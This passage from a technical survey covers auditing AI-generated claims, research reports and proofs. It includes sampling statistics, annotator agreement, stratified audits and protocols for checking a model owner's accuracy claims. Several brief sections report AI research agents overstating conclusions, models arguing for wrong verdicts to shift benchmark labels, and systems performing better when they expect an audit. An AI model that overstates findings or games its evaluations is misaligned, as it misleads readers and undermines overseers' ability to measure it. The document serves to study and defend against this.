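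Even a source that supports a claim may be outdated or disputed. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) discusses the claim that ADHD medication does not increase adults' risk of serious cardiovascular events. A 2011 study supports it, but newer studies with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. An auditor who read only the 2011 study would accept the claim and miss the newer evidence.

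### A worked example

Suppose a model writes this paragraph about Cardelan, an invented blood-pressure drug:

> In the Harrow trial, 600 adults took Cardelan and 600 took a placebo. Blood pressure fell by an average of 12 points in those who took the drug. Only 2 percent of them stopped because of dizziness. Cardelan also beat a placebo in the Linden trial, whose patients were all over 70. It therefore works at every adult age.

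The first three sentences cite the Harrow trial's paper, the fourth cites a paper on the Linden trial, and the last has no citation.

| Claim | Does the cited paper exist? | Does it say this? | Is the claim right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 people took the drug and 600 a placebo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blood pressure fell by 12 points on the drug | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 percent stopped because of dizziness | Yes | Yes | No, the journal later corrected the figure to 6 percent |
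| The drug beat a placebo in patients over 70 | No | – | Yes, according to the trial's real report |
| The drug works at every adult age | None cited | – | Undecided, as nobody under 40 took part |

Three of the five claims are right, so the paragraph's claim-level precision is 60 percent. Someone who checked only the citations would have accepted the wrong dizziness figure and rejected the correct result from the Linden trial.

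The model can easily fix these errors by changing 2 percent to 6 percent, citing the real Linden report and writing "from the age of 40" in the last sentence. Every claim is then correct, so precision is 100 percent.

The paragraph is still misleading, because blood pressure also fell by 9 points in the Harrow trial's placebo group. The drug accounts for only about 3 of the 12 points, but most readers will attribute all 12 to it. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) calls a statement "misleading" when it is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported. To catch such statements, the auditor has to work out what a reader would conclude from the sentence and check that too.

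The paragraph also omits a third trial, which stopped early because Cardelan damaged patients' kidneys. Checking the five claims can't reveal this omission, because none of them is about that trial. To find it, the auditor has to search for other trials or compare the paragraph with a list of what a good answer should contain. Suppose a doctor lists four essentials: the effect compared with a placebo, the dropout rate, the ages tested and the kidney damage. The repaired paragraph covers two of them, so its recall is 50 percent.

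### Omissions and overstated conclusions

Jung and colleagues measure recall in this way for health questions. They take their reference lists from the conclusions of Cochrane reviews, which experts write after a systematic search of the research. A model's answer scores well on recall if it covers the facts in the review's conclusion, and on precision if the review supports what the answer says. This method needs a trusted reference, and it treats a true statement as unsupported if the review does not mention it.

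The order of true statements can also mislead. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, took summaries of books and television episodes and had a model retell the same events in the wrong order, which changed what seemed to cause what. They measured how often a checker scored the original summary higher than the reordered one. A checker that verified each fact separately did so about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. The best checker that read the whole text reached 64 percent. That checker used GPT-4o mini, so a current model might do much better, but checking facts separately would still miss a change in their order.

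Research reports often contain conclusions that their sources only partly support. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett call this "smoothing" in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026). To measure it, they have one AI agent search a report's cited documents for support for each main conclusion, and another search them for limits and counterevidence. A judge then compares the conclusion with both sets of findings. By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol materially overstated 25 to 27 percent of its conclusions, Claude Opus 5.5 45 to 54 percent, and Gemini Deep Research 85 to 93 percent, depending on the set of questions.

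Those rates are uncertain. In a sample of the judge's findings of material overstatement, a human annotator agreed with only 62 percent, and two annotators who scored 73 claims on a five-point scale gave the same score to 58 percent of them. A plausible cause of the overstatement is that the models relied mostly on search extracts, which often leave out a study's limitations. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2 percent. When the researchers gave the models the full documents and told them to match their conclusions to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29 to 12 percent for Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet 5.

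### How many errors experts catch

Huang and colleagues tested how well experts audit AI-generated research reports in their own fields. The experts were PhD students. Each wrote six questions on topics they had published on, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about checking. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the 621 the students had to judge, and students had to do well on the hidden claims to receive full pay.

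The researchers planted an error in 120 of the 143 claims. For example, in one claim they changed "about one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300, and in another they described one of several factors behind students' test scores as the primary one. The other 23 claims were narrow statements that their sources clearly supported.

Working without AI verdicts, the experts judged 87 of the 143 known-answer claims correctly (60.8 percent). Because 120 of the claims contained planted errors, an auditor who rejected every claim would have scored 84 percent. Most of the experts' mistakes were missed errors. They missed between 33 and 56 of the 120, depending on how many of the 23 correct claims they accepted.

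The experts' 40 percent error rate may not apply to ordinary claims, because the planted errors were subtle and true claims were much rarer in this test than in a typical report. The sample was also small, with only five experts and three reports each. Still, the experts had chosen the topics and reports themselves, so someone auditing an unfamiliar report could easily do worse.

### Audit, then score

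The usual way to build a benchmark is to have experts label the claims once and then mark models against those labels. If a model notices an error that the experts missed, it loses a point. Huang and colleagues propose a method they call "Audit-then-Score", in which the labels can change:

1. Experts label each claim and give their reasons.
2. A model judges the same claims. Where it disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
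3. An auditor compares the two arguments and changes the label if the model's case is stronger.
4. The benchmark scores the model against the revised labels.

The experts audited three models, each stronger than the last. They knew that both their own labels and the models' verdicts could be wrong, but they didn't know how good each model was.

| Round | Known-answer claims labelled correctly | Claims that needed expert work |
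|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 60.8% | 621 |
| After auditing the first model | 80.4% | 361 |
| After auditing the second model | 86.0% | 247 |
| After auditing the third model | 90.9% | 182 |

In the first audit, the model judged 104 of the 143 known-answer claims correctly, compared with the experts' 87. It was right on 40 claims that the experts had got wrong, and they accepted its correction on 32 of these. It was wrong on 23 claims that they had got right, and they switched to its wrong answer on only 4. After the audit, 115 labels were correct, more than either the experts or the model had achieved alone. Some of the gain may simply come from looking at a claim again, since the study reports no comparison group that did so without a model's help.

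The experts and the model both got the remaining 16 claims wrong, and none of those labels changed. An audit happens only when the model's answer differs from the current label, so the method can't correct an error that they share.

*NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI news reporting, offers further evidence that a model's objections are worth rechecking. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that experts had called true but an AI judge had called false. In 60 percent of these cases, the judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, but some were still in force.

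### When models shape the standard

Revisable labels let a model influence the standard it is judged by. If models propose all the changes, label errors that match their shared mistakes will remain, while errors they can detect get corrected. The benchmark could then drift towards the verdicts such models tend to give, raising their scores even if they had become no more accurate. A model could have the same effect by arguing persuasively for a wrong verdict.

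Challenges from Huang and colleagues' own checking system, DeepFact-Eval, led to the label changes in the second and third audits. The system then scored 83.4 percent accuracy on the revised benchmark, compared with 69.1 percent for the best rival. Part of that lead may come from labels it helped to change.

Auditing only the disagreements also favors the model when it is tested on other people's benchmarks, because the review can raise its score but never lower it. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. After experts reviewed those cases, the researchers raised its estimated accuracy from 84.6 to 94.7 percent. Many of the 29 labels did look faulty, but nobody re-examined the 159 claims on which DeepFact-Eval and the label agreed.

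The best protection is a set of claims whose answers don't depend on the model or the current labels, such as the 143 hidden claims with known answers. The rise from 60.8 to 90.9 percent on these claims is good evidence that the labels improved. Huang and colleagues also plan to keep every version of the benchmark, record the changes, and have experts re-audit it once models have changed more than 5 percent of the verdicts. Auditing a random sample of claims on which the model and the label agree would help find the errors they share.

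### Checking a solution step by step

Written reasoning differs from a list of facts because each step may depend on earlier ones. A mistake in the third line of a proof can leave the next ten unsupported, even if each follows correctly from the line before.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a test of step-by-step checking built from 80 recent mathematics competition problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept 200 of them, containing 1,860 steps. Experts, most of them with advanced degrees in mathematics, labelled every step with access to the official solutions. Other people then reviewed the labels in three rounds, and the whole process took more than 500 hours.

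The experts marked a step as correct only if it was true and sufficiently justified. They gave no credit for a step that relied on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 58 percent of the steps were correct. The share of fully correct solutions can be far lower. For example, more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions had no faulty step.

Pandit and colleagues then asked 29 models to find the first error in each solution, or to report that there was none. GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 71 percent. This measure averages the share of flawed solutions in which the model named the exact step of the first error and the share of correct solutions it accepted. GPT-5 reached 77 percent when it judged each step separately and the researchers took the first step it rejected as the first error. The same change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 52 to 66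 percent, though some weaker models got worse.

Weak checkers failed mainly by accepting almost everything. When Claude Sonnet 4 checked the other two models' solutions, it accepted about 99 percent of the correct steps but caught only 25 percent of the wrong ones. Another model accepted a step that claimed a result for all inputs after proving it for only one, and a case analysis that omitted a case. Such gaps are easy to miss because every written sentence may be true.

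More thorough reasoning improved the checking, but a majority vote among many quick judgments by the same model hardly helped. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much better at mathematics, so the scores probably understate what AI can now do. The experts' labels are still useful for testing newer checkers that weren't trained on them.

### How long an audit takes

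The time per claim depends mostly on how much the auditor has to read to settle it.

| Study | What the auditors decided | Number checked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Whether small units of an agent's work were sound, given its records | About 8,800 units | 10 to 20 seconds per unit |
| Niwa and colleagues | Whether a page from a prepared set supported the claim | 1,913 claims | About 3 minutes per auditor, 9 for all three |
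| Pandit and colleagues | Whether a step in a solution was correct and justified | 1,860 steps | At least 16 minutes per step, including reviews |
| Huang and colleagues | Whether the scientific literature supported the claim | 944 claims | At least 25 minutes per claim, over all rounds |

The last two times are averages (total hours divided by the number of items), and the time per item varied a lot. Huang and colleagues found that a single difficult claim could take hours to check and that a report could contain hundreds of claims. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim, so checking an average answer, which had 11 claims, cost about $85.

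### When auditors disagree

Two careful auditors often reach different verdicts, just as software maintainers rejected some patches that their own projects had already merged. Raw agreement can make them look more consistent than they are, because two people who accept most claims will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

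In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, two annotators agreed on 94 of 100 claims. Each accepted roughly 80 percent of the claims, so they would have agreed on about 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Agreement tends to be high when auditors only have to decide whether a given source supports a claim, and lower when they have to decide whether the claim is true. *DEER* reports a kappa of 0.80 for judgments of support on 100 claims. The experts in *NewsBench*, who had to judge truth, reached only 0.39 on a similar scale. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts judged the same five medical claims from the same research abstracts, and their agreement remained low after several rounds of improvements to the instructions.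 More auditor training may not help if the evidence is thin or the claim is vague.

High agreement doesn't prove the auditors are right. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues found that a second expert from a slightly different field often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. Auditors should therefore record their verdicts separately before discussing them, and agreement figures should come from those first verdicts. Zhan and colleagues' two annotators had a kappa of 0.83 before discussion and 1.0 afterwards, but the 1.0 shows only that they resolved their disagreements.

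An audit also needs a rule for resolving disagreements, chosen before anyone sees the results. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) had a third annotator make the final decision, while *NewsBench* leaves the decision to senior fact-checkers. Niwa and colleagues let a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" override "not enough information", because the auditor who gave it had found evidence the others might have missed. If auditors gave opposite verdicts, the majority verdict stood, and two further people discussed the cases these rules left open. The rules settled 98 percent of the factual labels automatically, but they let one auditor who misread a page override two who had found nothing.

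When annotators disagree, it is sometimes better to leave the disagreement unresolved and show how it affects the results. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in AI-written papers, reports its results twice, once against one annotator's labels and once for only the claims on which both annotators agreed. *VeriTrail* (2025) suggests recording how auditors' verdicts were distributed and asking auditors to mark claims they are unsure about. Its annotators' agreement fell to 0.38 on claims that at least one of them had marked as uncertain.

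The choice of auditor can change a comparison between systems. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, one annotator labeled 16 percent of one system's cited claims and 6 percent of the other's as unsupported. The second annotator's figures were 16 and 10 percent, which narrowed the gap from about 10 percentage points to about 6.

An audit report should therefore give each auditor's verdicts as well as the final ones. Suppose two auditors check 100 claims. Both reject 10 of them, the first alone rejects another 4, and the second alone rejects another 8. They agree on 88 claims and find error rates of 14 and 18 percent. If a third auditor settles the 12 disputed claims and rejects 6, the final error rate is 16 percent. Readers who saw only that figure wouldn't know that different decisions on the 12 disputed claims could have put it anywhere from 10 to 22 percent.

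## Deciding how many outputs to audit

Most auditors check a sample because carefully checking everything a model produces would take too much work. The right sample size depends on what they want to learn. Estimating an error rate requires a different number of audits than finding a rare error does, and no sample can establish that every output is right.

Suppose a company has 10,000 outputs from one model. The table shows what each aim would cost if each audit cost $7.50, about what Niwa and colleagues paid per claim, or $86, OpenAI's figure for an expert's assessment of a professional deliverable.

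| Aim | Audits | At $7.50 each | At $86 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate an accuracy near 90% to within 2 points | 865 | $6,500 | $74,000 |
| Show that at most about 1% are wrong, if no errors turn up | 300 | $2,250 | $26,000 |
| Have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000 outputs | 2,995 | $22,500 | $258,000 |
| Establish that each output is right | 10,000 | $75,000 | $860,000 |

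All these figures assume that the auditor makes no mistakes, and the sample sizes also assume that the auditor chooses outputs at random.

### Estimating an error rate

If a share *p* of all outputs is right, the share that an auditor finds right in *n* random audits varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). About 95 percent of samples give a result within 1.96 standard deviations of *p*. For a margin of *m*, the auditor therefore needs

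*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*².

With *p* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.02, the formula gives 864.4, which rounds up to 865 audits. The auditor has to guess *p* beforehand, and the worst case, *p* = 0.5, requires 2,401 audits. Halving the margin to 1 percentage point requires four times as many audits. The size of the set matters much less. The formula assumes a very large set, so 865 audits are enough for a million outputs or a billion. A standard correction lowers the number to 796 for a set of 10,000 and to 464 for a set of 1,000.

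*OmniCoT* (2026), a benchmark of questions about panoramic images, reports an audit in which four annotators checked 348 of its 20,560 machine-generated questions and answers. It estimates that between 95.4 and 98.9 percent of the answers are correct, which corresponds to 10 wrong answers in the sample.

The formula behind that interval becomes unreliable when the sample is small or almost all the outputs are right. If an audit of 20 outputs finds no errors, the formula gives a margin of zero. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) compares it with several alternatives, including the Wilson interval, which in effect adds about two right and two wrong outputs to the sample. For 30 cases with a success rate of 88 percent, the simple interval runs from 76.3 to 99.6 percent and the Wilson interval from 71.9 to 95.5 percent. The choice of interval matters less in larger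 samples. For the 348 *OmniCoT* questions, the Wilson interval is 94.8 to 98.4 percent.

In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) calculated how often the simple 95 percent interval contained the true average in an artificial set of 1,000 items, where the quantity they measured was zero for most items. It did so only 91.3 percent of the time with 50 audits and 94.7 percent with 200.

### Finding rare errors

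If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, the chance that *n* random audits find no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*),

which is close to 3/*p*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. An error that occurs once in 1,000 outputs takes 2,995 audits to find with 95 percent probability. With only 300 audits, the chance of seeing it is 26 percent.

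The same formula gives an upper limit on the error rate when an audit finds no errors. If a random sample of 300 outputs contains no errors, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, because a higher rate would produce an error in at least 95 percent of such samples.

An audit may still find errors when the true error rate is below 1 percent. If the true rate is 0.5 percent, an audit of 299 outputs has only a 22 percent chance of finding none. Allowing for one error while still showing that the rate is below 1 percent requires auditing 473 outputs. The auditor has to choose the plan in advance, because enlarging the sample whenever an error turns up reduces confidence in the result below 95 percent.

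*KinyaMed* (2026) does this kind of planning for a system that sorts cases by urgency and should label fewer than 1 percent of critical cases as routine. Under its slightly stricter standard, an audit that finds no errors must cover 368 cases to pass. To have at least an 80 percent chance of passing, the audit needs 720 cases if the true error rate is 0.2 percent and 2,470 if it is 0.5 percent. It needs more cases when the true rate is closer to the 1 percent limit because the two are harder to tell apart.

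Making several claims at once also takes more audits, since each claim is another chance to be wrong. According to *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), 29 clean audits are enough to show that one system's error rate is below 10 percent. Showing this for ten systems with the same overall confidence takes 51 clean audits per system.

### When every output has to be right

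The *OmniCoT* audit found about 10 wrong answers. By the Wilson interval, the full set probably contains between 320 and 1,070 wrong answers, and the audit can't identify those outside the sample. A researcher can use the result to decide whether the benchmark is good enough for comparing models, but anyone who needs the answer to one particular question still has to check it.

If a company audits 300 of its 10,000 outputs and finds no errors, about 100 of the rest could still be wrong. If each output goes to a different patient or client, only a complete audit can find every error.

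Auditing every output doesn't catch every error, because auditors miss some. In a study by Huang and colleagues, experts who checked research reports missed more than a quarter of the planted errors. If 100 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong and the auditor misses 30 percent of them, 30 wrong outputs remain after the company has paid to audit all 10,000.

### Auditing by group

Stratified sampling often lets an auditor learn more from the same number of audits. The auditor divides the outputs into groups, samples each group at random and weights the results by group size. Suppose the model's reported confidence was high for 9,000 of the company's outputs and low for the other 1,000. The auditor checks 100 from each group and finds that 95 percent of the high-confidence outputs and 60 percent of the low-confidence ones are right. The estimated accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5 percent. Pooling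 the 200 verdicts without weights would give 77.5 percent, because the low-confidence group makes up half of the sample but only a tenth of the outputs.

The method works even if the model's confidence is miscalibrated, meaning it doesn't match how often the model is right. Confidence only determines which group an output goes into, and the auditor's verdicts determine each group's estimated accuracy. If the model's confidence is 99 percent for outputs that are right 95 percent of the time, the estimate for those outputs should be close to 95 percent. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the grouping wouldn't help, but it wouldn't bias the estimate either.

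Precision depends on how the auditor divides the audits between the groups. With 200 audits and the accuracies in the example, the typical error (the standard deviation of the estimate) is as follows.

| Method | High-confidence audits | Low-confidence audits | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 100 | 100 | 2.02 points |
| Simple random sample, no groups | about 180 | about 20 | 1.97 points |
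| In proportion to group size | 180 | 20 | 1.83 points |
| Neyman allocation | 160 | 40 | 1.73 points |

Neyman allocation minimizes the typical error by giving more audits to larger groups and to groups whose outputs are a mix of right and wrong. It requires knowing each group's accuracy, which the auditor can estimate from a small pilot sample.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested these methods on GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. They knew that 80.54 percent of the answers were right, but hid the verdicts and simulated an audit 5,000 times for each method and sample size. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence in each, a number from 1 to 100. With 200 answers audited, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when they audited the same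 number from every group, 2.46 points when they audited in proportion to group size, and 2.41 points with an ideal Neyman allocation.

The drop from 4.56 to 2.46 points is due more to the harm done by equal allocation than to the benefit of grouping. Most answers fell into one or two confidence groups, so equal allocation spent many of the 200 audits on groups that hardly affected the total. With 200 ungrouped audits, the typical error would have been about 2.76 points, by the formula for simple random sampling. Proportional allocation was therefore about as precise as 250 ungrouped audits, and equal allocation about as precise as 75.

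Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. On a second benchmark, which included images, all eight models were overconfident, one by 59.6 points. Stratified auditing still estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy there with little bias, though small audits were less precise.

In their pilot, Choi and colleagues audited 10 outputs from each group, then used the results to divide the remaining audits among the groups. Because the pilot affects how many further audits each group gets, simply pooling the two samples can bias the estimate. They therefore count the pilot outputs exactly as audited and use only the later audits to estimate the rest of the group. An LLM judge can sometimes reduce the number of audits further, but some audits then have to go into measuring the judge's own errors.

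### What the labels establish without random sampling

Suppose the auditor checks 865 of the 10,000 outputs and finds 778 right and 87 wrong. If the sample is random, the estimated accuracy of the whole set is 90 percent, give or take 2 points. Without any assumption about how the auditor chose the sample, we know only that at least 778 outputs are right and at least 87 are wrong, so the accuracy of the whole set could be anywhere from 7.8 to 99.1 percent.

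Choi and colleagues call such limits identification bounds. In general, if the auditor has checked a share *a* of the outputs and found a share *r* of those right, the accuracy of the whole set lies between

*a* × *r* and *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*).

The lower bound is the accuracy if every unaudited output is wrong, and the upper bound is the accuracy if they are all right. For a stratified audit, the bounds are calculated for each group and then averaged, weighted by group size. The gap between the bounds equals the share of outputs left unaudited, so narrowing it to 4 percentage points would take 9,600 audits.

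These bounds matter whenever someone has hand-picked the audited outputs. If a company publishes 865 verdicts without explaining how it selected the outputs, a reader can't rule out that the other 9,135 are much worse. The narrow 2-point margin comes entirely from the random selection, so an audit report should describe how the auditor selected the outputs.

### Ranking models

Comparing models usually takes more audits than measuring one, because the difference between two good models can be much smaller than either one's error rate. Opoku and Banahene examined this with five small open models and two benchmarks, GSM8K (school maths) and ARC-Challenge (science). They scored the models on rewritten versions of 200 questions from each benchmark. For each smaller sample size, they then drew 2,000 samples and checked how often these ranked the models in the same order as all 200 questions did.

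| Questions audited | GSM8K: pairs in the same order | GSM8K: whole ranking the same | ARC: pairs in the same order | ARC: whole ranking the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92% | 39% | 78% | 15% |
| 50 | 95% | 50% | 86% | 25% |
| 100 | 97% | 62% | 94% | 49% |
| 150 | 98% | 73% | 97% | 67% |

Even with only 25 maths questions, most pairs of models stayed in the same order, because most of the models' scores were far apart. The whole ranking was much less stable, because two of the models on each benchmark differed by only 1 point, and swapping those two changes the ranking.

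These figures are probably too optimistic for a new audit. Each smaller sample came from the same 200 questions as the ranking it had to match, so a sample of 150 contained three quarters of the questions behind that ranking. The ranking from all 200 questions may also have the closest models in the wrong order.

The formula for the margin of error can be used to calculate how many audits are needed to compare two models with similar accuracy. Suppose the models are right 90 and 91 percent of the time. If the auditor tests them on different random questions, a margin of 1 point on their difference requires about 6,600 audits of each model. Testing both on the same questions requires fewer, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. If exactly one model is right on 5 percent of the questions, about 1,900 questions are enough for the same margin.

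*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to models compressed to reduce running costs. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, showing that compression has changed a model's accuracy by less than 3 points takes a median of 962 questions. Lowering the limit to 1 point raises the median to 8,656. Comparisons that ignored that both versions answered the same questions were roughly half as precise.

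### What breaks the guarantees

All these sample sizes depend on random selection, but an auditor who wants to fix errors has good reason to start with the outputs that look suspicious. In the stratified example, auditing all 1,000 low-confidence outputs would find about 400 errors. But it would miss about 450 errors in the other group, and the accuracy in the audited group is 60 percent, compared with 91.5 percent overall. To fix errors and also estimate overall accuracy, the auditor can check every suspicious output and a random sample of the rest, then weight each group's result by the group's size.

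A random sample also represents only the outputs it was drawn from. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases for AI systems often don't follow the distribution of real use. Suppose an audit finds an error rate below 1 percent, and a new kind of request later grows to 5 percent of the total. If the model gets all the new requests wrong, the overall error rate could be nearly 6 percent. An updated model also needs a new audit, even if the requests stay the same, because the old sample doesn't represent its outputs.

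Errors that occur together make a sample less informative than its size suggests. Suppose an auditor checks ten claims in each of 30 reports and finds no errors. If a bad source tends to spoil every claim in a report, the audit amounts to 30 independent observations, not 300, and the upper limit on the error rate is 9.5 percent instead of 1 percent. Checking one claim in each of 300 reports avoids the problem. *KinyaMed* has the same problem because a program generated its test cases from a small number of phrases. The paper warns that its effective sample size is closer to the number of phrases than to the number of cases, so its planned sample sizes are too optimistic. In Anglin's simulations of texts grouped by author, intervals were accurate only when adjusted for both the smaller effective sample and the limited number of authors.

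More audits can't correct an auditor's mistakes. Suppose 10 percent of outputs are wrong, and the auditor catches 60 percent of the errors but also rejects 2 percent of the right outputs. The audit will then show an error rate of about 7.8 percent, however large the sample. If the auditor's own error rates are known, a formula from Choi and colleagues recovers the true accuracy:

(share accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted) / (share of right outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted).

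Here that is (0.922 − 0.4) / (0.98 − 0.4) = 0.9. Measuring those two rates requires outputs that somebody has checked for correctness in another way.

An auditor's mistakes matter most when errors are rare. If one output in 1,000 is wrong and the auditor rejects 1 percent of the right ones, ten out of eleven rejections are false alarms. The audit then can't show that the error rate is below 1 percent unless someone rechecks the rejections. That level of auditor error is realistic. In *TamilEOT* (2026), a study of when telephone speakers have finished their turn, 3 of 197 human labels (1.5 percent) turned out to be wrong on a second listen.

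Reviewers who miss errors must audit more outputs. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates how many records of AI agents' work a reviewer must read to show that fewer than 5 percent contain a violation. A reviewer who catches every violation must find none in 59 records, but one who misses half of them must find none in 119.

Finally, outputs may differ when the producer expects an audit. If a supplier or model produces better work under test conditions, a test that finds no errors is weak evidence about its ordinary work. The safest procedure is to record all outputs during normal use and choose the sample afterwards, when nobody can change them. A random sample from a single announced audit week would represent only that week. The prospect of an audit can also improve the work, but only work that the producer thinks might be audited.

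### When the model's owner does most of the work

The company that owns a model often has far more resources than an outside auditor, but it has a reason to exaggerate. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes protocols in which the owner does most of the evaluations and the auditor checks a small share of them, without having to trust the owner.

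Suppose the owner claims that 92 percent of a model's outputs are right. The auditor wants to accept the claim if it is within 1 point of the truth and reject it if it is off by more than 5 points. The simplest protocol has four steps:

1. The auditor collects a large random sample of inputs and sends it to the owner.
2. The owner runs the model on every input, evaluates the outputs and returns all the verdicts.
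3. The auditor rejects the claim if the share of outputs marked right is more than 3 points from 92 percent.
4. The auditor evaluates a few outputs chosen at random and rejects the claim if any of the owner's verdicts is wrong.

With 18,445 inputs, the sample's true accuracy is within 1 point of the model's overall accuracy at least 95 percent of the time. When it is, a claim that is off by more than 5 points differs from the sample's true accuracy by more than 4. To get within the permitted 3 points, the owner has to falsify more than 1 percent of the verdicts. By the formula for rare errors, 299 random checks then have at least a 95 percent chance of finding a false verdict. The sampling and the checks each fail at most 5 percent of the time, so a claim that is off by more than 5 points passes at most 10 percent of the time.

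The number of evaluations depends on the gap *g* between the two limits, which is 4 points in this example. As *g* shrinks, the owner's work grows in proportion to 1/*g*², but the auditor's grows only in proportion to 1/*g*.

| Gap | Owner's evaluations | Auditor's evaluations | Auditor's evaluations without the owner's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 18,445 | 299 | about 865 |
| 1 point | 295,111 | 1,197 | about 13,830 |

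The last column uses the formula for a margin of half the gap at 90 percent accuracy. At $86 per evaluation, the auditor's cost for a gap of 1 point falls from about $1.2 million to $103,000. The owner's cost is about $25 million, so the protocol makes sense only if the owner can evaluate outputs much more cheaply or several auditors can use the same work.

In the general form of the guarantee, the auditor accepts a sufficiently accurate claim from an honest owner with a probability of at least 2/3, and accepts a sufficiently inaccurate claim with a probability of at most 1/3. Repeating the protocol makes both kinds of mistake rarer. The bound on accepting inaccurate claims holds even if the owner has unlimited computing power and knows everything about the model and the inputs. The guarantee doesn't cover claims whose accuracy falls between the two levels.

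The auditor still has to collect all 18,445 inputs. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can work with far fewer when the inputs come from real use and the accuracy isn't close to 0 or 100 percent. The owner's help does little to reduce the number of audits for claims of near-perfect accuracy, because an auditor working alone needs only 299 to reject any error rate above 1 percent, as calculated earlier.

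A public program that generates synthetic inputs makes the auditor's work easier. The parties fix the model and the rules for judging it, then let an unpredictable public event, such as a lottery draw, determine which inputs the program generates. The owner evaluates the model on them once, and any number of auditors can check the results. But the guarantee covers only synthetic inputs. If real inputs follow a different distribution, accuracy on them can differ from the certified accuracy by as much as the distance between the two distributions, and the protocol doesn't measure that distance.

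The protocol also requires the owner to keep the model unchanged after learning the audit inputs, and to send all the verdicts before finding out which ones the auditor will check. An owner who could retrain the model on those inputs would pass without improving it for anyone else.

The owner and the auditor may also honestly disagree about whether an output is right. Couteau and colleagues give a version of the protocol that tolerates this if the gap is more than twice the average disagreement. Disagreement should be close to zero for code judged by a fixed set of tests. But two people who check the claims in a report might disagree on 12 percent of them. The gap would then have to exceed 24 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish a good model from a mediocre one.

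## Combining a few audits with many automated judgments

An LLM judge can examine all 10,000 of a company's outputs for far less than auditing them would cost. But judges make mistakes, so the share of outputs a judge accepts can differ from the share that are right. To correct for this without assuming the judge is accurate, the company can audit a random sample, compare the auditor's verdicts with the judge's, and use the comparison to adjust the judge's result for the whole set.

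### How a judge's mistakes distort the result

Suppose 80 percent of the outputs are right, and the judge accepts 95 percent of the right outputs (its sensitivity) and 30 percent of the wrong ones (its false-positive rate). Out of 10,000 outputs, it accepts 7,600 right ones and 600 wrong ones, or 82 percent of the total. It also rejects 1,400 wrong outputs, so 90 percent of its verdicts are right.

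The result is only 2 points too high because the judge's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out at this accuracy, but they may not at other accuracies.

| Outputs that are right | Outputs that the judge accepts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 86% | 86% |
| 95% | 92% |

This judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. If one model is right 80 percent of the time and another 95 percent, the judge's scores for them differ by about 10 points instead of 15. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated a similar judge in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The usual 95 percent confidence interval around the share of accepted outputs almost never contained the true accuracy, except at the few accuracy levels where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out.

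Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge grades models on yes-or-no questions by comparing their answers with its own, and every model gets right every question the judge gets right, plus some the judge gets wrong. The judge counts each of those extra right answers as an error, so the best model comes last.

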